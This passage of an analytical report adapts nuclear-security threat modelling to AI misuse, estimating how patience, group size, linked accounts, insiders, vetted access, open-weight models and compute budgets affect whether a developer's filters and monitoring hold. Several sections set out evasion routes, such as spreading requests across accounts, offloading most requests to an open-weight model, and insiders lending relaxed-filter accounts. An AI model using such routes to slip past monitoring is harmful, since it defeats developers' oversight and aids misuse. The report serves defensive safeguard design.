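A novice would probably also leave a lot of evidence. In the laboratory trial, participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the 39 sessions. The example safety case assumes that a novice could benefit from no more than 3 answered harmful requests a day. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one request may take several prompts and many prompts would be harmless. Still, a real novice might well leave more evidence for monitoring than the safety case assumes,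 although most of those 900 prompts would be hard to tell from a biology student's.

Long computer intrusions can still go unnoticed. Of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, 42% had lasted a week or less before detection, but about 12% had lasted more than six months, according to figures cited by Zhang. Company networks differ from AI services, where the developer can read every prompt. Still, a developer that relies on finding people within 6 weeks should measure how long its own monitoring takes, including for the slowest cases, because many could take longer than 10 weeks even if the average is 6.

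With an open-weight model, there is no monitoring to measure. If the person in the base case could run the model privately and still needed 10 weeks to get the help they wanted, they would fail if they were willing to try for only 4 weeks but succeed if they were willing to try for 39.

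## Group size and organisation

A person with 39 weeks to spend may also have accomplices. In an attack on a nuclear plant, the number of attackers is simply the number of people who take part. For an AI service, it could mean any of four numbers (the examples are invented):

| What is counted | Example | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| People in one group | 6 | The group's skills and how much it can do in a week |
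| Accounts the group holds | 30 | How much of the group's activity each account reveals |
| Groups trying independently | 10 a year | The chance that somebody succeeds |
| AI agents working for the group | 100 | How much computer work it can do without more people |

A design basis threat gives the total number of people in one attack, whether they come as a single team or several. It doesn't need to include anything like a number of accounts, because each intruder can be in only one place at a time. A profile of an AI misuse actor would need to include accounts and agents, since one user can hold 30 accounts and leave 100 agents running overnight.

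Whether people work together also matters. If ten people work separately and each gives up after 4 weeks, they all fail at a task that takes one person 10 weeks. As a group, they have 40 weeks of labour between them.

### What a larger group can do

Members of a group can have different skills, so one member's expertise doesn't describe the whole group's. Suppose a plan needs four skills, and a model has a 50% chance of making up for each missing skill. A person with one of the skills has three gaps to fill and succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5³). A group of three people, each with a different one of the skills, has only one gap to fill and succeeds 50% of the time.

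Without the model, both attempts would fail. The uplift is therefore 12.5 percentage points for the person working alone and 50 for the group, even if all four people have the same level of training. A group that already had all four skills would get no uplift. The model adds the most danger here when a group already has nearly all the skills, and a developer can't identify such a group from one member's education.

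Members can also work in parallel, though only on tasks that don't depend on each other. If 5 of the 10 weeks of work in the base case have to happen in sequence and six people share the rest equally, the job takes about 5.8 weeks (5 + 5/6).

Zhang divides groups into five tiers, each of which adds one feature to the tier before:

| Tier | People | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Siloed | 1 to 4 | Starting point: everyone shares all the work |
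| Group | About 4 to 12 | Informal leadership |
| Specialized | 12 to 30 | Defined roles, with a few people coordinating |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command, and the ability to recover from failure |
| Institutional | More than 100 | Knowledge that outlasts individual members |

The middle tiers come mainly from Joshua Kilberg's 2012 model of terrorist organisations, which classifies them by leadership, specialised roles and central command. Kilberg applied it to 254 cases between 1970 and 2007. For the smallest tier, Zhang draws on research about lone attackers. Borum, Fein and Vossekuil (2012) treat acting alone as a matter of degree, which depends on how much direct help a person gets and how much they decide for themselves. Someone who carries out an attack alone may therefore still have had help.

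Zhang also cites Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), who found that larger and better-connected terrorist organisations were more lethal. This may be partly because successful attacks help a group recruit, so that lethality increases size.

The tiers tie a group's structure too closely to its headcount. A group of six falls in the second tier, where nobody has a specialised role. But a biologist, a chemist and four programmers would almost certainly divide the work by subject, and this division may be most of what they gain from working together. A developer using the grid would do better to record the number of people and the division of roles separately.

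Meta's "small cells" comes closer to describing a group than OpenAI's "novice", though neither company says how many people it means. The abilities Meta lists for its small-cell scenario, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and explaining science to non-experts, would be equally useful to one person. So Meta's public description doesn't explain how having several members changes the danger.

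A developer would have to test teams to find out what an organised group could do. Zhang warns that tests with one person in one session may underestimate such a group, and suggests giving participants several sessions and letting them divide the work.

### Separate accounts, one operation

Monitoring that assesses each account separately captures only part of what a group does. If six people make 60 suspicious requests between them, each account might show only 10, which could pass for a student's curiosity. A reviewer who knew the accounts were linked would see all 60.

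Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes coordinated accounts on a much larger scale. It accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. The aim was to copy the models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

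Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many of the prompts also looked harmless. A typical one asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The purpose became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and had coordinated timing.

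Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It tightened verification for the types of account that resellers most often exploited, and shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It was also developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for distillation.

Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later put Alibaba's training queries at 151 million.

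Anthropic competes with these companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, so it has an interest in how people see them. But NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes similar accusations against six companies, including all four above. The US agencies also say that the companies spread their activity over several providers to avoid detection at any single point. Even a developer that links all its own accounts may therefore see only part of an operation.

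The companies behind these campaigns wanted material to train their own models, which takes an enormous number of answers. That volume helped to expose them. Six people who wanted help with a weapon might need only a few hundred answers, so they would be much harder to detect. They would probably also have far less money for accounts than a large technology company. The campaigns are good evidence that one operation can control thousands of accounts, but weak evidence of how many a terrorist group would use.

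### Six people in the base case

Suppose the person in the base case has five accomplices, and getting the dangerous help still takes 10 weeks. The six spread their activity over several accounts, so monitoring takes 12 weeks to find the group, compared with 6 weeks for one person.

| Attacker | Weeks they will spend | Weeks needed | Weeks until found | Do the safeguards hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
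| One person | 4 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| One person | 39 | 10 | 6 | Yes, through detection |
| Six people | 4 | 10 | 12 | Yes, because they give up |
| Six people | 39 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Six people whose accounts the developer links | 39 | 10 | 6 | Yes, through detection |

Patience and group size defeat these safeguards only in combination. A developer who tests one attribute at a time would miss this kind of pair.

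The group with only 4 weeks might still succeed if its six members could divide enough of the work. They would finish in time if only 2.8 weeks of the work had to be done in sequence and they shared the other 7.2 equally (2.8 + 7.2/6 = 4). A safeguard that forces people to work in sequence, for example by making each step depend on the last answer, would therefore be more useful against a group than one that adds work they can share.

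One person with several accounts could delay detection as much as six people could, so the number of accounts matters more for account monitoring than the number of people. OpenAI recognises this in its proposed safeguards, which include monitoring "aggregate usage patterns" as well as individual requests.

Linking accounts also produces false positives. Thirty students on the same virology course may ask similar questions in the same week from the same university network. The more readily a developer treats similar accounts as one group, the more often it will investigate or block students like these.

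### AI agents in place of people

When AI agents do much of the work, as they now do in cyberattacks, the number of people in a group is a less reliable guide to what it can do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A political hacker, several criminals working separately and a state espionage operator each ran sustained campaigns against multiple victims. In Anthropic's judgement, each campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. One criminal broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The criminal then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

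People in these operations still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. An attacker may therefore need someone to make decisions but no longer need a team to carry them out.

Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity supports the same conclusion. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account a risk score and found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). The median account used AI for 16 attack techniques, a range that might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

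The account with the highest possible score belonged to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The account used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute its danger to how its operators connected an AI agent to hacking tools, which let the agent carry out many stages of an attack without waiting for instructions.

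Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, so six people sharing an account would count once, and one person with six accounts could count six times. The results are good evidence that skill is a poor guide to risk, but they can't show how many people were behind each account. They also cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to classify.

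Agents can also make the number of accounts a poor guide to the number of people. Meta's list of abilities that could enable large-scale fraud includes creating and managing tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts with minimal human help. Meta doesn't mention accounts on AI services, but an agent with that ability could probably manage those too.

An AI agent can plan an experiment for a biological or chemical weapon, but a person usually has to carry it out. A group's headcount is therefore still a useful indicator of how much laboratory work it can do, at least until automated laboratories can do most of that work. For the computer-based part of a plot, a developer may learn more from how many AI agents the group can afford to run than from its headcount.

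### Do larger groups get caught?

A developer might reply that it needn't worry much about large groups, because their plans tend to leak. Any member may confide in a relative, quarrel with the others or turn out to be an informer. US nuclear officials used a similar argument against assuming a larger attacking force.

Suppose each member has a 1% chance each week of giving the group away (an invented number). With *n* members, the chance that the police have found the group after *w* weeks is

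1 − 0.99^(*n* × *w*).

For one person, this is about 10% after 10 weeks, while for six people it is 45% after 10 weeks and 90% after 39 weeks. If this is roughly right, the extra members are a serious liability, and a group that needs most of a year will probably never carry out its attack.

But the group in the base case needs only 10 weeks to get the model's help, and it has a 55% chance of staying undiscovered for that long. The police may well arrest its members before they can use what they have learned. Arrests would reduce the risk to the public, but the developer's safeguards would still have failed, and somebody may have passed on the model's answers.

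The distillation campaigns give some support to the idea that large operations expose themselves. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior staff. It also caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But by the time Anthropic published its findings, the three companies had obtained millions of answers.

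Leaks can't be relied on to stop a large group, since Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and still carried out two deadly sarin attacks. One case can't establish how often large groups escape detection. Kilberg's data can't either, because it comes from a database of terrorist attacks, which would tend to miss groups that the police broke up before they attacked.

AI agents weaken the argument further. Someone who uses agents instead of five accomplices has nobody to quarrel with, so under the same assumptions their chance of exposure to the police after 10 weeks falls from 45% to 10%. The developer may be able to offset some of this drop if the model is closed, because the agents' work passes through its systems, but it has no record of that work if the model is open-weight.

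## Help from insiders

One accomplice in the right job may be enough for a person who wants dangerous help from an AI model. The US nuclear design basis threat in the Code of Federal Regulations assumes that attackers have knowledgeable inside help. It also lists "an internal threat" as a separate item, presumably to cover insiders who act without an outside force.

### How nuclear planners describe insiders

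According to the IAEA's 2020 guide to insider threats, insiders have access, authority or knowledge of the site that outsiders lack, and any one of these can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters with little physical access to a facility could still issue a counterfeit order to deliver material elsewhere. Insiders can hold any post, and the IAEA also counts vendors, contractors, inspectors and emergency crews who have only occasional access.

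The guide sorts insiders by what they know and what they are willing to do:

- An unwitting insider helps without realising it, for example by clicking a malicious link that gives an attacker their login.
- A passive insider only supplies information, and would probably stop if identification became likely.
- An active, non-violent insider might open a door, ignore an alarm or steal material. They may risk detection but probably not identification.
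- An active, violent insider is also willing to use force against colleagues.

The IAEA's model design basis threat also records the insider's role, such as security guard, maintenance technician, material handler, computer administrator or outside vendor. The role largely determines which protections fail. For example, a guard can ignore an alarm but may not be able to open the vault.

For an AI service, an insider's position matters a great deal, as does whether they only pass on information or act themselves. Violence matters little, because entering a prompt doesn't require getting past guards.

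### Three kinds of AI insider

"Insider" could mean three kinds of people in a plot that uses an AI model. A developer insider is an employee or contractor of the company that runs the model. A vetted user belongs to an organisation that the developer has approved for a less restricted version. A laboratory insider has no connection to the developer, but their job gives them access to a laboratory or restricted materials.

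| Insider | What may stop working | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer insider | Refusals and filters, if they can reach an unrestricted internal version; monitoring, if they can exempt an account | Internal logs, approval by colleagues, limits on what each job can reach |
| Vetted user | Identity checks, which they have already passed; many of the filters in their field | Monitoring, blocks on clearly malicious requests, loss of access, the police |
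| Laboratory insider | None of the developer's safeguards; some of the outside controls on materials | All of the developer's safeguards |

If a developer insider takes the weights out of the company, hardly any of these safeguards remain, as with an open-weight model.

The laboratory insider still has to get past every filter, but can do more with the answers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose safeguards let 10% of people get the help they want, and 2% of those without a laboratory could turn that help into a weapon, compared with 30% of those with one. With the same safeguards, the overall chance of success is then 0.2% for the outsider and 3% for the insider, or 15 times as high.

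Some laboratory insiders could succeed without the model, so this doesn't mean that it provides 15 times as much uplift. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he was a laboratory insider who already had the expertise he needed. A model would probably help a technician or a maintenance contractor more, because they may have access to the same rooms without knowing what to do there. An insider may have only some of the IAEA's three advantages, and an AI model can supply some of the missing knowledge.

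One person can also be two kinds of insider. The organisations with the best case for a less restricted biology model tend to have laboratories and may work with dangerous organisms, so a disloyal member of staff could have both access to the model and the means to use its answers. This combination is credible in the IAEA's sense because a single job provides both.

### One week instead of ten

In the base case, a person would need 10 weeks to get dangerous help past the safeguards, but they would give up after 4 weeks, and monitoring would find them after 6. If a friend at an approved organisation lends them an account with relaxed filters, the work takes 1 week, so they finish before they would give up or monitoring would find them.

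Less active help has a smaller effect. The table also includes a passive insider, who only explains how the filters work and what tends to trigger a review. All the numbers are invented.

| Inside help | Weeks needed | Weeks until found | Actor who will spend 4 weeks | Actor who will spend 39 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Safeguards hold | Safeguards hold |
| A contractor at the developer explains the filters | 5 | 8 | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
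| A vetted user lends an account | 1 | 6 | Safeguards fail | Safeguards fail |
| The actor works in a laboratory | 10 | 6 | Safeguards hold | Safeguards hold |

A framework that mentions "insiders" without saying which kind could therefore mean anything from no change in these results to complete failure.

Monitoring also has less time to detect misuse. At a 15% chance of detection per week, the overall chance falls from 80% over 10 weeks to 15% over one. Requests from the insider's account may also look less suspicious. If the insider studies malware or viruses for a living, the chance of detection per request might fall from 2% to 0.1%, which would cut the overall chance for 100 requests from about 87% to about 10%.

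The developer has an advantage over vetted users because it knows who they are. A vetted user who is caught risks their job and perhaps prison, while a stranger who loses an account can try again under another name. But someone who lends out a login may not expect anyone to trace the requests, and an unwitting insider doesn't know they are taking a risk.

### Which thieves a security standard covers

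Anthropic's standards for protecting model weights have distinguished between insiders by their access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons. The standard covered theft by terrorist organisations, organised criminals and the company's own employees, but a footnote divided the employees into two groups:

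- Basic insider risk comes from people who have no access to the systems that process model weights, either permanent or temporary.
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from people who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic promised robust controls against the first group and excluded the second from the standard. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes, which describes the amendment as minor.

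The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it is defined by access, not skill. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour on the right system counts as sophisticated, while a brilliant hacker in the sales department counts as basic. Defining insiders by what they can reach is sensible, and close to the IAEA's row for the insider's post. But excluding sophisticated insiders removed the people best placed to take the weights.

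The same policy excluded some very capable outsiders, such as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, because the model was not expected to meaningfully help them do harm. That reasoning is much weaker for insiders, because an engineer with access to the weights may know nothing about biology but could pass them to somebody the model would help a great deal.

A developer can leave a group outside a security standard and still have controls against it. By October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans that included an insider threat programme, multi-person approval for access to weights, and temporary access with the fewest possible permissions. It also said it was committed to strengthening its protections against insiders for higher security levels. Some exclusion was probably unavoidable, since the people who build a model need to work with it and tight controls slow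 their research.

### Insiders who use the model

An employee can misuse a model without stealing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses this at one threshold, for models that can automate AI research, where it recommends that developers account for unauthorised changes to the models and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by monitoring or other controls.

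As part of its own plans for this threshold, Anthropic wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, whether by human insiders or AI systems, and have AI systems search the logs for worrying behaviour.

The policy's recommendations on biological and chemical weapons don't mention insiders. One of the "relatively small teams" they mention could include an Anthropic contractor, but a safeguard designer wouldn't know from the wording to plan for one. OpenAI's phrase "internal or external" actors includes employees but doesn't distinguish between roles, such as receptionist and engineer.

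The policy's priorities are understandable, because a model that can automate AI research may be more valuable to a disloyal employee than one that helps with a known weapon, and only a small fraction of the people who might want such a weapon will know anyone at an AI company. But an employee who can reach an unrestricted model can do so whatever the model's most dangerous ability is. If Anthropic believes insider help with known weapons is too unlikely to plan for, it could state that assumption, as the IAEA advises officials to do when they exclude an adversary.

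### Vetted access and its weak points

Vetted users probably far outnumber developer insiders with comparable access. Anthropic offers three routes to Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026: a verification programme for cybersecurity, another for life sciences, and a security product for business customers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity programme is needed because the filters on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, which also hinders people who find and fix vulnerabilities.

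That programme has had three tiers since October 2026. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, summarises the conditions. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. Individual researchers can apply for the Defense tier, which is for work such as analysing malware and responding to intrusions. The Red Team tier, for people who test defences by attacking them, accepts only organisations. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data.

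OpenAI runs similar schemes for biology. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, for government teams, national laboratories, universities, companies and non-profits working on biological defence. OpenAI pairs this access with user controls and monitoring, and can narrow or withdraw it. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful.

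These terms give OpenAI clear grounds to act against an approved user who breaks them. But withdrawing access from someone who needs only one week works only if OpenAI notices the misuse within that week. The 30 days of records that Anthropic keeps by default for Mythos would cover a full week of misuse and help investigators afterwards, but keeping records would not by itself stop the misuse.

Vetting also replaces some of the protection that filters would otherwise give. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described assessing a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its work as a "compensating control" for adjusted safeguards. This is a reasonable way to keep outsiders away from the less restricted model, but it adds little protection against approved users, who have already passed the vetting and face weaker filters.

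The 2025 policy required alternative controls for trusted users to provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Whether they do depends on the attacker. Vetting plus monitoring might easily match a filter against a stranger, but stopping a disloyal approved user depends almost entirely on monitoring. The policy's red-teaming requirement would not have tested this, because it applied to generally accessible systems. A developer could do so by giving a red team a genuine vetted account and measuring how long the team goes unnoticed.

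The number of approved people matters as well. Suppose that 1 in 50,000 of them would misuse their access in a given year (an invented rate). With 1,000 users, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 2%. With 10,000 users, it is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 18%.

OpenAI already plans to involve thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in its cybersecurity scheme. Each additional defender may be well worth the risk, but a developer can't judge that without estimating how many approved users might be dishonest or careless.

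Careless users may be the more common problem. According to the Korean summary, members of Anthropic's Defense tier must adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, and anyone who copies one can generally use it, so this change reduces the damage an unwitting insider can do. It does much less to stop a user who knowingly lets a friend use the model at their desk.

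A partner's employees can also be insiders. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that approved government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service. The 2025 policy already required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might be different. An actor profile for such a service would have to consider the partner's administrators as well as the developer's.

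Customers can also pass on access. If Anthropic's allegations about distillation are correct, the commercial resellers involved show how one business can give access to people the developer never assessed, although these resellers weren't part of a vetted programme.

### What carries over from nuclear security

Thick walls don't delay an employee with a key. The IAEA similarly warns that delays may not work against an insider whose existing login gives them privileged access to a computer system. It recommends relying more on prevention, detection and response. Its main measures suit the three kinds of AI insider to different degrees:

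| Nuclear measure | Developer insider | Vetted user | Laboratory insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability checks | The developer can check and recheck its staff | The developer checks the organisation, which has to check its people | Only the laboratory's employer can do this |
| Limits on access | Separate permissions for each job | Relaxed filters for one field and one project | Limits on rooms and materials |
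| Two-person rule | Practical for copying weights | Practical for a few especially risky uses | Practical in the laboratory, not in a private chat |

Reliability checks look for reasons someone might become disloyal or open to blackmail, such as debts, addiction or a grievance against their employer. The IAEA recommends repeating the checks during employment, because motives can develop later, and checking network administrators more often than human resources staff. An AI developer can do much of this with its own employees, within the limits of privacy law.

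The developer can't easily do the same for thousands of people at other companies. A manager at an approved laboratory is more likely than the developer to notice that a colleague has become bitter or desperate, so the developer depends on that laboratory's standards. An individual researcher in the Defense tier may have no manager to notice such a change.

**Limits on access** carry over better. The IAEA advises operators to divide up areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have everything needed for an attack. An AI developer can similarly relax its cyber filters for a malware analyst while keeping its biology filters in place, then end this access when the project finishes. OpenAI's government programme for biology already emphasises authorised users and work with defined limits.

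The IAEA warns that an insider might repeatedly take small quantities of less protected nuclear material until they have an amount that would need much stronger protection. A vetted user could similarly collect harmless-looking answers over several months that add up to something dangerous. Nuclear operators guard against gradual theft partly by keeping precise accounts of their material. A developer can tally a user's requests, but has no unit for measuring how much dangerous knowledge the user has accumulated.

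**The two-person rule** requires two authorised people to keep each other and the material in view. Both need enough training to recognise a forbidden act. Anthropic's plan to require multiple approvals for access to weights closely resembles this rule. The approach suits weights because few people should need access, and those who do can usually wait for a colleague.

The two-person rule depends on the second person's honesty and attention. If 1% of staff would steal the weights and the two approvers are independent, the chance that both would is 0.01%. But if the second person approves half of all requests without looking, the chance that the first person is dishonest and succeeds is about 0.5%. The IAEA warns that long friendship can make pairs complacent, and recommends rotating them.

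Nobody could approve every prompt in this way. OpenAI's government programme includes expert review of scientific results that the model has helped produce, so a second person sees legitimate work, but a dishonest user would not submit the dangerous answers. An automated monitor checks every request and won't be swayed by friendship, but an insider may be able to learn what it misses.

Nuclear operators can also set false targets to expose insiders who look for sensitive information. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights for the same purpose. Fake weights could catch a thief inside the company, but not a vetted user who asks dangerous questions through a legitimate account.

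If all of these measures fail, a nuclear operator may still be able to recover the stolen material. A developer can withdraw an insider's access and report them to the police, but it can't take back an answer the insider has already passed on.

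## Equipment, money and tactics

An actor who knows nobody at an AI company or an approved laboratory can still work faster with better equipment. The guns, explosives and drills in a design basis threat don't help anyone get past a filter, so an AI actor profile has to list different equipment.

### Getting the help and using it

In an attack on a nuclear plant, the same explosives can get the attackers in and destroy equipment. In a biological or chemical plot that relies on an AI model, getting in and doing damage mostly require different equipment:

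| Equipment | Getting help past the safeguards | Turning the help into harm |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More attempts in less time | Large effect on a cyberattack, small effect on laboratory work |
| Software | Automates some of the work | Same as for computing power |
| Paid specialists | Supply skills the actor lacks | Can do practical work |
| Other AI models | Reduce what the guarded model has to supply | Can advise on practical work |
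| Laboratory and materials | No effect | Often essential |
| Means of delivery | No effect | Often essential |

Only the middle column directly affects how strong the safeguards must be. A filter is equally hard to get past whether or not the user owns a laboratory. The laboratory affects how much harm can follow if the filter fails, and so how often a developer can tolerate failure. NIST points out that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than an AI model does.

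Meta groups computing power with restricted materials and laboratories, but these are barriers to different steps. Assuming that an actor has no laboratory could justify a lower estimate of the harm, but it would have no bearing on whether the actor could get past a refusal.

The separation is weaker for cyberattacks, in which the same computers and AI agents can work on the safeguards and then on the victim.

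### The missing part

Nuclear planners already have to consider equipment that replaces skill. Li, Rowland and Hewes warn in *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities* that ready-made malware toolkits reduce the knowledge, commitment and time an attacker needs. They sort hackers into three groups: those who know ordinary computer systems, those who also know industrial control systems, and those who know both as well as the physical processes of the target plant. A toolkit built for electricity grids gives its user much of the knowledge about control systems but none about a particular reactor. In their model, only the third group can sabotage a plant badly enough to cause unacceptable radiological consequences.

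A capable open-weight model could play a similar role to the toolkit. The actor can run it privately for everything it does well and need the guarded model only for the rest.

Take the earlier example of 100 suspicious requests, which together gave an 87% chance of detection at 2% each. If an open-weight model can handle 90 of them, only 10 remain, and the chance falls to about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). The remaining requests probably concern the most dangerous part of the plan, so filters may be more likely to flag them. If the chance per request were 10%, the overall chance would be about 65%. (All these numbers are invented.)

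A developer that tests only its own model would overlook risks that arise when someone splits a task between several models. Meta tests models with the tools that people could add to them, but says only that it "may" also explore how these risks arise. That is a weak commitment, because any user can split a task this way.

How much an open-weight model can supply depends on how far it trails the best closed models. The best open-weight models are still some months behind. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeats that estimate.

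The gap can be much smaller on a specific dangerous skill. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, according to Zhang. One test can't show that the models were equally useful for a whole project, but it is a reason not to assume that a general lag applies to every subject.

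The gap also affects how much a person can gain by waiting. Someone willing to spend 39 weeks, or about nine months, might be able to wait for an open-weight model that matches today's guarded one. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay such a person by only six months to a year, unless open-weight developers leave out the dangerous knowledge. That delay is still useful if governments and laboratories use it to work on other defences.

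### Three weeks instead of ten

In the base case, getting the help takes 10 weeks, the person gives up after 4, and the developer would find them through monitoring after 6. Suppose a good open-weight model and better software cut the 10 weeks to 3. The person now finishes before they would give up or the developer would find them, so the safeguards fail. The person's training and patience haven't changed, and they still work alone.

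Smaller savings have different effects on patient and impatient people:

| Weeks that better tools save | Weeks needed | Actor who will spend 4 weeks | Actor who will spend 39 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Safeguards hold | Safeguards hold, through detection |
| 3 | 7 | Safeguards hold | Safeguards hold, through detection |
| 5 | 5 | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
| 7 | 3 | Safeguards fail | Safeguards fail |

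The developer could respond by finding people sooner, but that would be difficult. With a 15% chance of detecting each person in a given week, it would catch only about 39% of them within 3 weeks (1 − 0.85^3).

It could also make the remaining work harder. If the open-weight model replaces 7 weeks of the work, stricter filters on the subjects it covers would only block honest users. Filters that add more than a week to the other 3 weeks would again stop the person who gives up after 4. Knowing what open-weight models can do therefore helps a developer decide where to make its filters stricter.

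### What a larger computing budget buys

The best evidence on computing power comes from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026. For this study, AISI and the security company Irregular gave AI agents much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns.

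Recent models performed better with token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved at 10 million tokens, but agents solved them with up to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other subjects and newer models. One measure was the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

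These budgets cost little, though they sound enormous. An average run at AISI's limit cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, 100 runs would cost about $1,000, so scoring a model on 100 attempts rather than 5 looks easier to justify. In a real attack, however, a failed attempt may alert the victim.

The pattern of doublings also shows how precise an actor profile needs to be about money. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, an actor with ten times the budget gains about 18 points. A developer can therefore misjudge an actor's budget by a factor of two without much effect on its estimate of the actor's success rate, but not by a factor of 100.

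Both AISI studies tested whether models could solve cyber tasks, not how strong safeguards were, so they bear most directly on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An actor might also use computing power to search for weaknesses in a filter, but these results can't show how much that would help.

Extra computing doesn't help with every task. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. For a biological plot, this suggests more computing power may give a novice more answers without helping them tell which are right.

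*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers report a model's ability as a curve over computing budgets instead of a single score. It also warns that a curve may be flat either because extra computing doesn't help or because the test's rules kept the model from using it. A developer with such a curve could look up the score at the budget it assumes for an attacker, but without an assumed budget it couldn't tell which score applies.

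### How much money attackers have

Money is useful against safeguards only if the actor can turn it into something else. Zhang accordingly separates infrastructure, which is what an actor already controls, from financial capacity, which is what they could still acquire. Each of Zhang's five funding tiers has examples of past attacks and of what the money could buy in AI, all in 2026 dollars:

| Funding | Past attack or plot | AI spending at this level |
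|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 (at most about $75) | A consumer subscription |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted bombings of German trains in 2006 and of an airliner in 2009 | Heavy paid use of a model |
| $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | A computing cluster for retraining an open-weight model |
| $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the Conti ransomware group | Large-scale retraining of open-weight models for malicious use |
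| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | Training a frontier model from scratch |

The novice in the example safety case has "less than $30,000", which falls in the second tier. Most of the costlier European plots in Zhang's data fall in the same tier, so the figure looks reasonable for a typical terrorist.

The cost of past attacks is less reliable as an upper limit on attackers' budgets, because it reflects what they spent rather than what they could have spent. A rich attacker who needs only a knife still spends very little. Attackers also choose methods they can afford, and nearly all of these attacks involved knives, bombs or hijacked aircraft. The few groups that attempt biological or chemical weapons may have much more money, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

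AI also changes what each tier can buy. AISI notes that as the cost per token falls, abilities that were once too expensive may become affordable to more people. If prices fell by 90%, an actor with $1,000 could run as many attempts as one with $10,000 could before. If a profile assumes a sum of money, reviewers would need to recalculate how much computing power it buys at every review.

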